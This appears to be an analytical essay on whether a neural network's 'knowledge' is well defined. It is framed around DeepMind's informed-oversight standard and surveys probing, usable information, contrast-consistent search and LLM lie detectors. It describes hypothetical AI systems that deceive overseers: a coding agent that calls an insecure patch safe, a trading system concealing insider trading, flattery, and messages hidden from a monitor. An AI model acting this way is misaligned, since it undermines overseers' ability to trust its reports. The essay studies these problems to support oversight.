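# Whether "what the model knows" is well defined for neural networks

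## The oversight standard and what it assumes about a model's knowledge

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it further with feedback. People, or programs standing in for them, mark the model's outputs as better or worse, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like those marked better more likely. This method depends on the marks being accurate. A rater who cannot tell a sound legal contract from one with a harmful clause on page 900 will reward both, and training will then favour whichever looks better. The difficulty grows as models become more capable than their raters at the task.

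In April 2025, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set a research target for this feedback in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It should be as good as the feedback of a human who understood all the reasons an AI system had for producing its output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. This can be called the parity standard, because it would put the human on a level with the machine. Nobody can yet meet it for systems that outperform their overseers.

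The standard requires a human to understand all of a system's reasons, which assumes that the system has reasons and that there is some fact about what it knew when it answered. We usually take this for granted with people. But a neural network is a long list of numbers with a recipe for multiplying them, and it is not obvious that the question "what does it know?" has one correct answer (philosophers would say a determinate answer). If it doesn't, nobody could tell whether a given piece of feedback met the standard.

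### Weights, activations, context and probes

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below with a large table of stored numbers, applies a simple function, and passes the result up. In a language model, text enters as lists of numbers, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word.

The stored numbers are the weights, which are set during training and don't change with what the user types. The intermediate results are the activations, which the network computes anew for each input. The context is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, any files it has opened, and its own earlier output. With the same weights, a different context produces different activations and often a different answer. A fact such as the capital of Peru is stored in some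 form in the weights and is available in every conversation, while the user's name is available only if it appears in the context.

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose the fact is whether a piece of code is secure. The researchers run several thousand code samples through the network, each of which they have already labelled safe or unsafe, and record the activations at some layer as a vector h. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that

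p(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b)

comes out high for the unsafe samples and low for the safe ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally they try the probe on samples it has not seen. If it does well there, the activations carry information that separates safe code from unsafe code. The probe sits outside the network and its verdict has no effect on what the network writes.

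### How DeepMind defines "know"

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could cause severe harm into four areas. In misuse, a human user intends the harm. Structural risks arise between many people and systems, with no single one at fault. The other two areas, misalignment and mistakes, differ in what the AI system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. This distinction matters because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering (tests, checks on each action, deployment in stages) and do not cover them in the rest of their paper, whereas they set out a programme of oversight, monitoring and security for misalignment.

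Shah and colleagues define "know" in terms of reasons, and describe their definition in a footnote as "very expansive". An AI system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or in its training process. A factor counts, and the system "knows" it in this sense, if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations, even if the system cannot put it into words. *Extrinsic reasons* lie in the outside world. In their example, a system makes a joke about death, which would normally be funny, to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody told the system about the funeral, so the harm is a mistake.

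Their examples show how much the standard counts as knowledge. In one, part of a loan-approval model changes its evaluation depending on the applicant's protected status. In another, an assistant infers whether the user likes an argument and grades the argument to match. The intrinsic reasons for that flattery include the fact that raters gave better marks during training to answers they agreed with. So a factor can count as known because of how the network came about, even if no present state of the network corresponds to it. Ordinary usage is narrower, since a pupil does not know what a teacher's prejudices were just because they influenced the pupil's style.

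Shah and colleagues derive the principle of *informed oversight* from this definition. An overseer could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output, and always endorsed such outputs correctly. Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks what they are. The system either answers honestly or decides to hide them, and a fully informed overseer would see that decision in the system's cognition. "Everything the system knows" covers all the information in the system, including rules of thumb built in by training, which Shah and colleagues compare to a person's unconscious biases.

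The two passages are not quite consistent. An intrinsic reason is something the system could in principle predict, yet the overseer's list is supposed to include things the system can neither explain nor predict. The most likely way to reconcile them is to let "in principle" cover whatever a probe could extract, and to take "cannot predict" to refer to the system's own reports. The definition then needs some limit on the probe, which it does not state, because a probe does its own computing and a powerful enough one could work out things the network never did. For example, if the activations preserve a computer program's text well enough to reconstruct it, they also determine every bug in it, but few people would say that a model knows every bug in every program it has read.

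The border between misalignment and mistakes depends on that limit. One of the mistakes Shah and colleagues cite is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and told people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. If someone trained a probe that could detect sarcasm in that system's activations, one could argue that the system "knew" the remark was sarcastic and that the incident was misalignment, even though the system had not changed.

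In practice, the laboratory pursues a more modest aim, *amplified oversight*, which applies informed oversight to a single input and its output. Its definition, the parity standard, describes a human who "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and who had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The two conditions overlap a little, since a person with unlimited time could rediscover much of what a machine had worked out. But reflection cannot supply information the person never had, such as a pattern the network learned from millions of documents, or reveal why the network produced this particular output. For both, the standard depends entirely on the condition about reasons, which raises the problem of defining what the model "knows".

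The usual plan is to have AI systems help humans find the reasons. In debate, the method Shah and colleagues favour, two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. If one copy gives an answer that is not to the best of its knowledge, the other can expose this and win. If the debate is about a contract of several thousand pages, for example, the judge needs to read only the few lines in dispute. Some reasons may be hard to bring out this way because they are statistical patterns with no short description in words. Shah and colleagues hold that oversight should still take account of them.

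Many experiments on debate use a reading test in which the debaters see a passage and the judge does not. Shah and colleagues note that hiding the passage gives a clear working definition of the intrinsic reasons behind an answer. The definition is clear only because the experimenters supplied the information, and when a model is in ordinary use there is no hidden passage to point to.

### Informed oversight before 2025

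The phrase is older than DeepMind's use of it. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders credits the problem to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote about it in 2016. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made it one of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and acknowledged that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of the topics. They ask how to use reward to train a system whose actions help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

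Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, has a more formal version. A strong agent B, which cares about some quantity U, oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y, and B chooses the reward B(y) that A receives. B wants the reward to make A maximise U(y) as well as it can. This works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict the direction of the estimate's error. B may find such an estimate hard to produce even though it is smarter than A, because A may have arrived at y through reasoning that B has not done.

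The entry illustrates this with a Sudoku. A solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of the solution. B wants to reward partial grids that someone could complete. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match A's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment is good. In another example, B wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. It cannot detect such messages, so it must give every cat picture the same score. The cases differ because A can prove that its Sudoku fragment is sound by showing the rest of the grid, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean, only that it contains a message.

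One remedy is to let B see A's thought processes along with the action, but Arbital notes that B must then understand something about how A's mind works. Another remedy, which Saunders attributes to Christiano, is to have A explain each action and to reward it based on the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the hope that the trainer will act like a meticulous boss who grills an employee about a report and punishes any justification that seems subversive.

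Each of these examples stipulates what the agent knows. A has a completed grid, and the employee has an account of the report which he can give or withhold. In the early literature, researchers mostly assume that the information exists and study how to get it out. Taylor and colleagues offer a loose definition, on which a system "has beliefs" about a rich and complex domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it. That may be enough to decide that a system has beliefs, but it gives no way to find out which beliefs it has.

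### Knowledge and belief

In ordinary English, one can know only what is true. Someone who thinks Hamburg is the capital of Germany believes it but does not know it. Philosophers have long argued about what else knowledge requires, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five of their answers into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. The paper tests some of these conditions on an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using the sentence "platypuses are mammals".

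| Definition | What the model must do to know a sentence | Platypus test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, in a strict sense | The sentence is true; the model believes it, believes all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Fails |
| Justified true belief | The sentence is true, the model believes it, and a justification for it can be found | Passes |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | The sentence is in the model's store of knowledge | Not tried |
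| Intellectual virtue | The sentence is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | Not tried |
| Predictive use | The model probably knows the sentence and its relevant consequences | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the strict definition the model does not know that they are mammals. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the same model gave a sound one, so it does know under a definition that accepts such an explanation as evidence.

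No one could meet the strict definition, because a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, including unproved ones. The version based on predictive use relaxes this by counting only relevant consequences, but Fierro and colleagues concede that "relevant" is ambiguous. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. These results make it hard to argue that "know" has an agreed meaning that a laboratory could simply adopt, though a poll cannot settle what knowledge is.

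For oversight, "what the model knows" has to include false beliefs as well as true ones. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that trades on the stock market. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it is caught insider trading. The result may be a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has learned to forget the fraudulent step. A complete list of the system's true beliefs would omit the false one that explains the trades. So "know" in the parity standard has to mean something like "take to be so", rightly or wrongly, which fits the quotation marks that Shah and colleagues put around the word. The belief doesn't have to be justified either, because a baseless hunch that affects the output is as much a reason for it as a well-founded belief.

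Asking what a model believes, rather than what it knows, simplifies the philosophy but makes measurement harder. A test with an answer key can show what a model gets right, and a long run of right answers is rarely luck. A wrong answer is much less informative, because it may result from a false belief, the lack of any belief, a slip or a lie, and the answer key doesn't show which.

### Everything a go program knows

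The board game go is a good test case for the demand because the domain is small and nobody has to worry about hidden motives. KataGo, a strong go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are promising, and the search plays out possible continuations. It is unclear what would count as knowing everything that KataGo knows about go.

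Knowing everything the program knows about go might mean playing as well as it does. That requires superhuman skill, and a player could perhaps reach it with quite different ideas about the game. It might mean predicting every move the program makes, but someone could do this perfectly by running a second copy of the program, without learning anything. A more natural reading is that the program takes certain statements to be true, such as "White is winning" or "this group of stones is dead", and that the challenger should come to know them all. This seems fine for many positions. But the network's estimate may come down to a weighted sum of thousands of features of the board, with weights that have no simpler description than the list of them. People who are happy to say that the program knows a group is dead disagree about whether those weights are part of what it knows about go or only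 how it works.

It might be enough to have a reliable source for the answer to any question about how the program evaluates a position, even if no one could hold all the answers in mind at once. Chess endgame tables are a clear example. They list every position with a few pieces left and record who wins. Their contents are explicit but far too long for anyone to learn.

KataGo may evaluate a move differently if it searches for longer. With unlimited computing, a program could work out the best move in every position from the rules of go alone. So if a program knows whatever it could eventually work out, every go program that has the rules knows perfect play. If it knows only what it has worked out so far, then what it knows depends on how long it has searched.

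A defender of the standard can reply that a word with borderline cases may still have clear ones. Nobody doubts that the program knows a hopelessly surrounded group is dead. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that talk of knowledge in machines is meaningless. It helps the parity standard less, because the standard requires *all* of the reasons, including the borderline cases.

### A coding agent and its patch

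The same difficulties arise in work people already give to language models. Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files, to fix a fault in a login page. The agent writes a patch, a small change to the program, and reports that the patch is safe. In fact the patch puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker take control of the database. Researchers apply a probe for insecure code to the activations from the moment the agent wrote its report, and the probe's output is "unsafe". Later someone shows the patch to the same model in a fresh session and asks for a security review. The model answers that the patch is unsafe and points to the right line.

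What the company has seen so far fits three accounts of whether the agent knew its patch was unsafe. First, the agent may have known and lied. Second, it may have believed the patch was safe. In that case, the probe had detected some surface feature of risky code that had no effect on the report, and the reviewing session made a new judgement that the writing session had never made. Third, the information may have been available for reviewing but not for writing, with no single belief behind the two answers.

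The choice of account hardly affects the patch's grade, which should be low once the overseer learns of the flaw. It does affect how to judge the sentence "the patch is safe", which on the first account is a deception that training should eliminate and on the second is an honest error. Under DeepMind's definitions, the first account makes the incident misalignment, while the second makes it look more like a mistake, if the probe's reading really had nothing to do with the output. The parity standard is also meant for patches that no human can check unaided. For those patches, the overseer may have little to go on except conflicting evidence from the report, the probe and the review.

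The standard has definite content in a case like this only if three questions can be answered. The first is what the model believed about the patch. The probe and the report conflict, so we need a reason to count either as the model's belief. The second is in which setting the model believed it. The standard concerns what the system knew when it produced the output, but the review happened later, in another context, under an instruction to look for faults. The third is which of the model's beliefs produced the output. A model may carry the information that a patch is unsafe and still write "safe" for an unrelated reason, such as nearly every report in its training data ending that way. An overseer with a full list of the model's beliefs would therefore still not know why it wrote what it did.

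## Knowledge as information that can be read out of the network

DeepMind's probe test uses a scored experiment to assess what a model knows. But the score depends on how much computation the probe itself is allowed to do, and the definition doesn't specify this.

### What activations can hold

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the text a model receives and Y a fact that researchers care about, such as whether a patch is safe. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at X. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after looking. The difference is the mutual information:

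I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It counts everything that an observer with unlimited time and skill could infer about Y from X.

A network with fixed weights computes its activations R from X and from nothing else. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no such computation can add information about Y:

I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The computation need not lose any information either. If different inputs always produce different activations, the input can in principle be worked out from the activations, so the activations contain as much information as the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The proof assumes that no two sentences share the same activations,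 which is a mild assumption if one ignores the rounding that real computers do.

This argument also applies to untrained networks. A network with random weights also produces different activations for different inputs, so it preserves just as much information about the input. Suppose the input is "The city of Paris is in France" and Y is whether the sentence is true. A probe large enough to contain an atlas could recover the words from the random network's activations and look up the answer. By this measure the random network knows geography, even though the probe contains all the geographical information.

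### A chess position nobody has solved

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and every game must end, so each position has a fixed result under perfect play, either a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. For most positions with more than a few pieces, nobody has worked out which. The position X still determines the result Y, so H(Y | X) is zero, and activations that preserve the position carry complete information about the result. Under a definition that puts no limit on the probe, any network with such activations therefore knows the result.

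Suppose a chess coach built on a language model recommends a natural-looking move that loses by force, in a line fifty moves long that no person or machine has ever calculated. Anyone would call that a mistake. But the advice was bad because the move loses, and an unlimited probe could predict that from the coach's activations. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is an intrinsic reason, so the coach counts as misaligned.

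One could count only probes that people can train. Training needs labelled examples, which don't exist for most chess positions. People have them for endings with a few pieces, because endgame tables list every result. Under this restriction, the same bad advice from the coach in the same ending would change from a mistake to misalignment once somebody finished the table for that ending, even though the coach had not changed.

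The same thing happens outside board games. As an example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid, does not realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. Suppose that the agent's context included two years of sensor readings from which a sufficiently skilled engineer could have deduced that the line was worn. An unlimited probe could then predict the fault, so the power cut would count as misalignment. Only cases like the joke at the funeral, where the input leaves the decisive fact open, would still count as mistakes. The classification would then depend on whether the input contained enough information to settle the fact, not on what the system worked out for itself.

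### Limiting the probe

The obvious fix is to specify which probes count. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) supplied the mathematics, using a similar puzzle about encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing could break the code, but the message is useless to anyone who can't break it.

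Their definition starts from a set V of permitted predictors, which they call a predictive family. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, either after seeing an input x or after seeing nothing (written ∅), and pays a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the true value. The best average penalty within the family replaces Shannon's entropy:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

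I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The second line defines usable information as the amount by which seeing X helps the best predictor in the family V. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is smaller, the data processing inequality fails, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, as does a network whose layers turn raw text into features that a simple probe can read. This definition avoids the absurd conclusion about the random network. The random network still holds the words of the sentence about Paris, but a simple probe can extract little geography from them.

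Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N samples. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of N and grows with the richness of the family of predictors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the idea to choices made by AI agents, calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's. It also describes a single-case version, which compares how much probability the best predictors give to the right answer with and without the input. This score is negative when the right answer gets less probability with the input than without it. The oversight standard needs a measure like this because it concerns one output at a time.

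A small example shows how much depends on the family of probes. Suppose the coding agent's patch changes two files that both handle text typed by visitors. Exactly one file should clean the text before it reaches the database, because an attacker can get in if neither does, and names such as O'Brien are garbled if both do. Let a be 1 if the first file cleans the text, let b be 1 if the second does, and suppose the agent's activations contain only these two bits. The patch is correct if exactly one bit is 1, a function called exclusive-or and written a ⊕ b. In the table, all four combinations are equally common, and the last two columns give the probability each probe assigns to the patch being correct.

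| First file cleans (a) | Second file cleans (b) | Patch correct (a ⊕ b) | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A linear probe has the form σ(w₁a + w₂b + c). The four cases sit at the corners of a square, with the correct patches at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Training with the usual penalty drives w₁, w₂ and c to zero, so the probe always outputs 0.5 and its accuracy is 50%. A line placed by hand could classify at most three of the four corners correctly. A two-layer probe first computes u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1). The combination u − 2v is 1 for the correct patches and 0 for the others, so this probe's accuracy is 100%. The same activations therefore provide zero bits of usable information about the patch for the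 linear family and one bit for the two-layer family.

The agent has registered what each file does, but the two families disagree about whether it has combined these facts, and so about whether it knows that its patch is faulty. If the network had computed a ⊕ b and stored the result as a third number, a linear probe could read it off directly. The main argument for simple probes is that they credit the network only with computation it has already done.

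### Checking whether the probe did the work

Researchers were asking how simple a probe should be before this theory existed, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe does well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

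A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Despite its similar accuracy on the real task, the second probe looks like much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because its control score shows that it could learn almost anything about individual words. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so which layer seems to represent grammar better depends on the measure.

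Pimentel and colleagues rejected the whole approach. To measure how much information the activations hold, they argued, one should always use the best probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it. They also saw no reason to penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model itself scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. The result casts doubt on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

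Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when copied into another run. Success rates differ between earlier and later states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The paper gives scores as AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All fifty probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone doesn't explain their scores. But a control rules out only the shortcut its designers thought of. *Understanding AI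 from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore somewhat overstates what high selectivity shows when it takes it to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

Some probes are now very large. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train decoders to interpret activations. A decoder that can discuss activations in ordinary language has considerable knowledge of its own. If it reports that the agent's activations represent a security flaw, the agent may have identified the flaw, or the decoder may have recovered the code from the activations and identified the flaw itself.

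Using only linear probes does not fully solve this either. In 2024, Rohin Shah suggested to the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks that language models which linearly represent two features will often linearly represent their exclusive-or as well, even with no apparent use for it. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, supported Shah's claim. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained the word "not". From the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt had exactly one of two features, starting with "Alice" and containing "not". It is hard to see what use the model would have for that combination. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer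 beat the 75% accuracy that a linear classifier can reach without any help from the network.

The effect is not universal. One reader tried a different model on product reviews and got above 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. A popular explanation in the discussion was that features interfere with each other, so the network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a linear probe can pick up the difference. Some participants, including Shah, also expected such by-products to be weaker than the features a model needs. That would explain why linear probes often work on new kinds of data, which they should not if every accidental combination were as strong as the features the model needs. Still, a linear probe might detect that exactly one file cleans the text even if the agent never combined the two facts for any purpose.

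### Beliefs that no probe can find

Probes can overstate what a network knows, but they can also miss things. Suppose two networks each classify whether two children are siblings from their photographs. The first compares the photographs using a square table of learned weights. Training makes the table nearly symmetric, so swapping the photographs hardly changes the output. The second network stores only half of such a table and uses each number twice, so swapping the photographs cannot change the output, whatever the training data contain. Both networks treat being siblings as mutual. The first encodes this in its weights, and further training could undo it. In the second, it comes from the architecture, the fixed recipe for combining the weights, and no weight or group of weights encodes it.

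A probe would not find the belief that siblinghood is mutual in either network. To train a probe, researchers need some inputs for which the fact holds and others for which it fails, but siblinghood is mutual whichever pair of photographs they use. The fact's entropy is therefore zero, and so is the usable information about it for every family of probes.

An overseer would want to know about this, even though one may hesitate to call it a belief when the second network has no way to represent the contrary. If someone reused the design to judge whether the first person is the second one's parent, it would give the same answer for a parent and child in either order, and one of those answers would have to be wrong. DeepMind's definition could just about cover the case, because it counts anything present in the system or its training process as a possible intrinsic reason, but the test it offers,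 a probe on the activations, does not.

### The search for a truth signal

A probe for unsafe code is trained on labeled examples, but the oversight standard is meant for cases where no human knows the correct labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by searching the activations for something with the logical consistency that beliefs should have.

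Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It runs both versions through the model, records the activations, and subtracts the average for each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves stand out less. Then it trains a linear probe p, without any labels, to make the following sum as small as possible over all the questions:

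[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term is small if the probabilities the probe assigns to a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confident outputs. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged, so further information is needed to tell which is which.

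Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most suggestive result came from an attempt to mislead the models by showing them several wrong answers first. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still have the right answer internally while it wrote the wrong one. These models are small by present standards and the result is old, but it shaped much of the later research.

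A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the logical test is far too easy to pass. Their first proof takes two lines. Let h be any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]², which is zero. One of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the minimum in the second term is zero too. The probe gets a perfect score while reporting only whether the number of letters is even. They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that tracks an arbitrary property and has the same score.

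The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not whether they can be linear or whether training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the probes had learned to perfectly separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Whether contrast-consistent search learned this split depended only on its random starting values.

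In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another, Alice answered example questions correctly unless they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes predicted the answers Alice would give about companies, though she had not yet given any. Accuracy on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions also rose when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally, and there was no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

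Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probe may have detected whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, an exclusive-or of simple word features, rather than Alice's opinion. Their main argument holds either way. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own. Adding more logical requirements would therefore not single out the model's beliefs. Burns had suggested that there might be only a few such candidates, so that one could list them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many. They also don't think labels solve the problem, because finding out what a model knows, as opposed to what we know, is "not currently a well-defined procedure". Shah was later first author of the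 agenda whose standard depends on such a procedure.

### Models with a known second answer

Researchers can test a truth probe by training models to give correct answers in one context and known wrong answers in another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Each answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a particular kind of error if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output should then give Bob's answers, while one that had learned to detect the truth should still give Alice's.

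Most of the probes continued to track the true answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC, measured against the true answers, between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. On questions harder than those in its training data, the same method recovered 75% of the gap. The average end points in that test were 0.53 and 0.87, so this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it was trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was trained, as its inventors intended, on all the questions mixed together.

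These results are good evidence that a network can carry the right answer in a readable form while it writes a wrong one. The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable towards the output. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the correct answers into each model, so they could treat Alice's answers as its knowledge and Bob's as an act. Applying the oversight standard to an ordinary model requires finding out which answers count as its knowledge. Nobody has decided that in advance, and a probe could recover either set of answers from the same activations.

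In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models speaking as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight lie-detecting probes they tried failed, particularly when the true and false answers both came from the same character. Without that control, a probe can do well just by detecting that the model is in character. It is also unclear whether a character's false answers should count as lies, since a model that plays a conspiracy theorist faithfully is in one sense reporting that character's beliefs accurately.

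Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and the three detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these. The fourth, which uses the model's written reasoning, still reached 82% accuracy (averaged over lies and honest answers). This result is partly circular, because Cooney had also used the written reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Such circularity is hard to avoid, since checking a belief detector requires some other test of what the model believes.

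### Truth directions that move

A linear probe defines a direction in activation space, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. If every model had a single truth direction that worked for all subjects and prompts, that direction would be a strong candidate for the model's own representation of what is true. The convention for choosing a probe would then hardly matter, because any reasonable probe would identify the same direction.

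Levinstein and Herrmann gave early evidence against this in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). They re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true statements from false ones. None of the training statements contained a negation. As they recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the probes did not generalise at all to sentences with "not", even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore not tracking truth, because a probe that tracks truth should change its classification when a statement is negated.

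Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer an explanation. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four models and report mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers. At the fourth layer, a probe could separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones of the same form almost perfectly. But when applied to negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always labelled true ones false and false ones true, with an AUROC near zero. These probes seem to have detected whether the city and the country go together, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled both kinds of sentence. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore have concluded either that probes generalise to negated statements or that they don't.

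The direction also varied with the task. It appeared early in the network for simple facts and much later for arithmetic. Statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, were the hardest for the probes. A probe trained on the same kind of statement with two cities scored 0.57 on them, barely above chance, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. So a linear probe could read the information, but along a different direction.

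When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction moved again, almost at right angles to the old one. But the question sometimes helped. With it, probes trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities perfectly at a late layer, compared with a score of 0.96 without it. This suggests that the model represents truth more uniformly when it is asked to judge it.

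The study covers only models of two to nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's best, and only linear probes that read the last position of the prompt. A larger model might have a more stable signal, and even these models may have a non-linear one. The longer tasks also had longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Even so, it is hard to maintain that there is a single truth direction for a linear probe to find. The coding agent writes its report without being asked whether the patch is safe, so a direction found by asking may be the wrong one for determining what the agent took to be true as it wrote.

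### What the choice of probes settles

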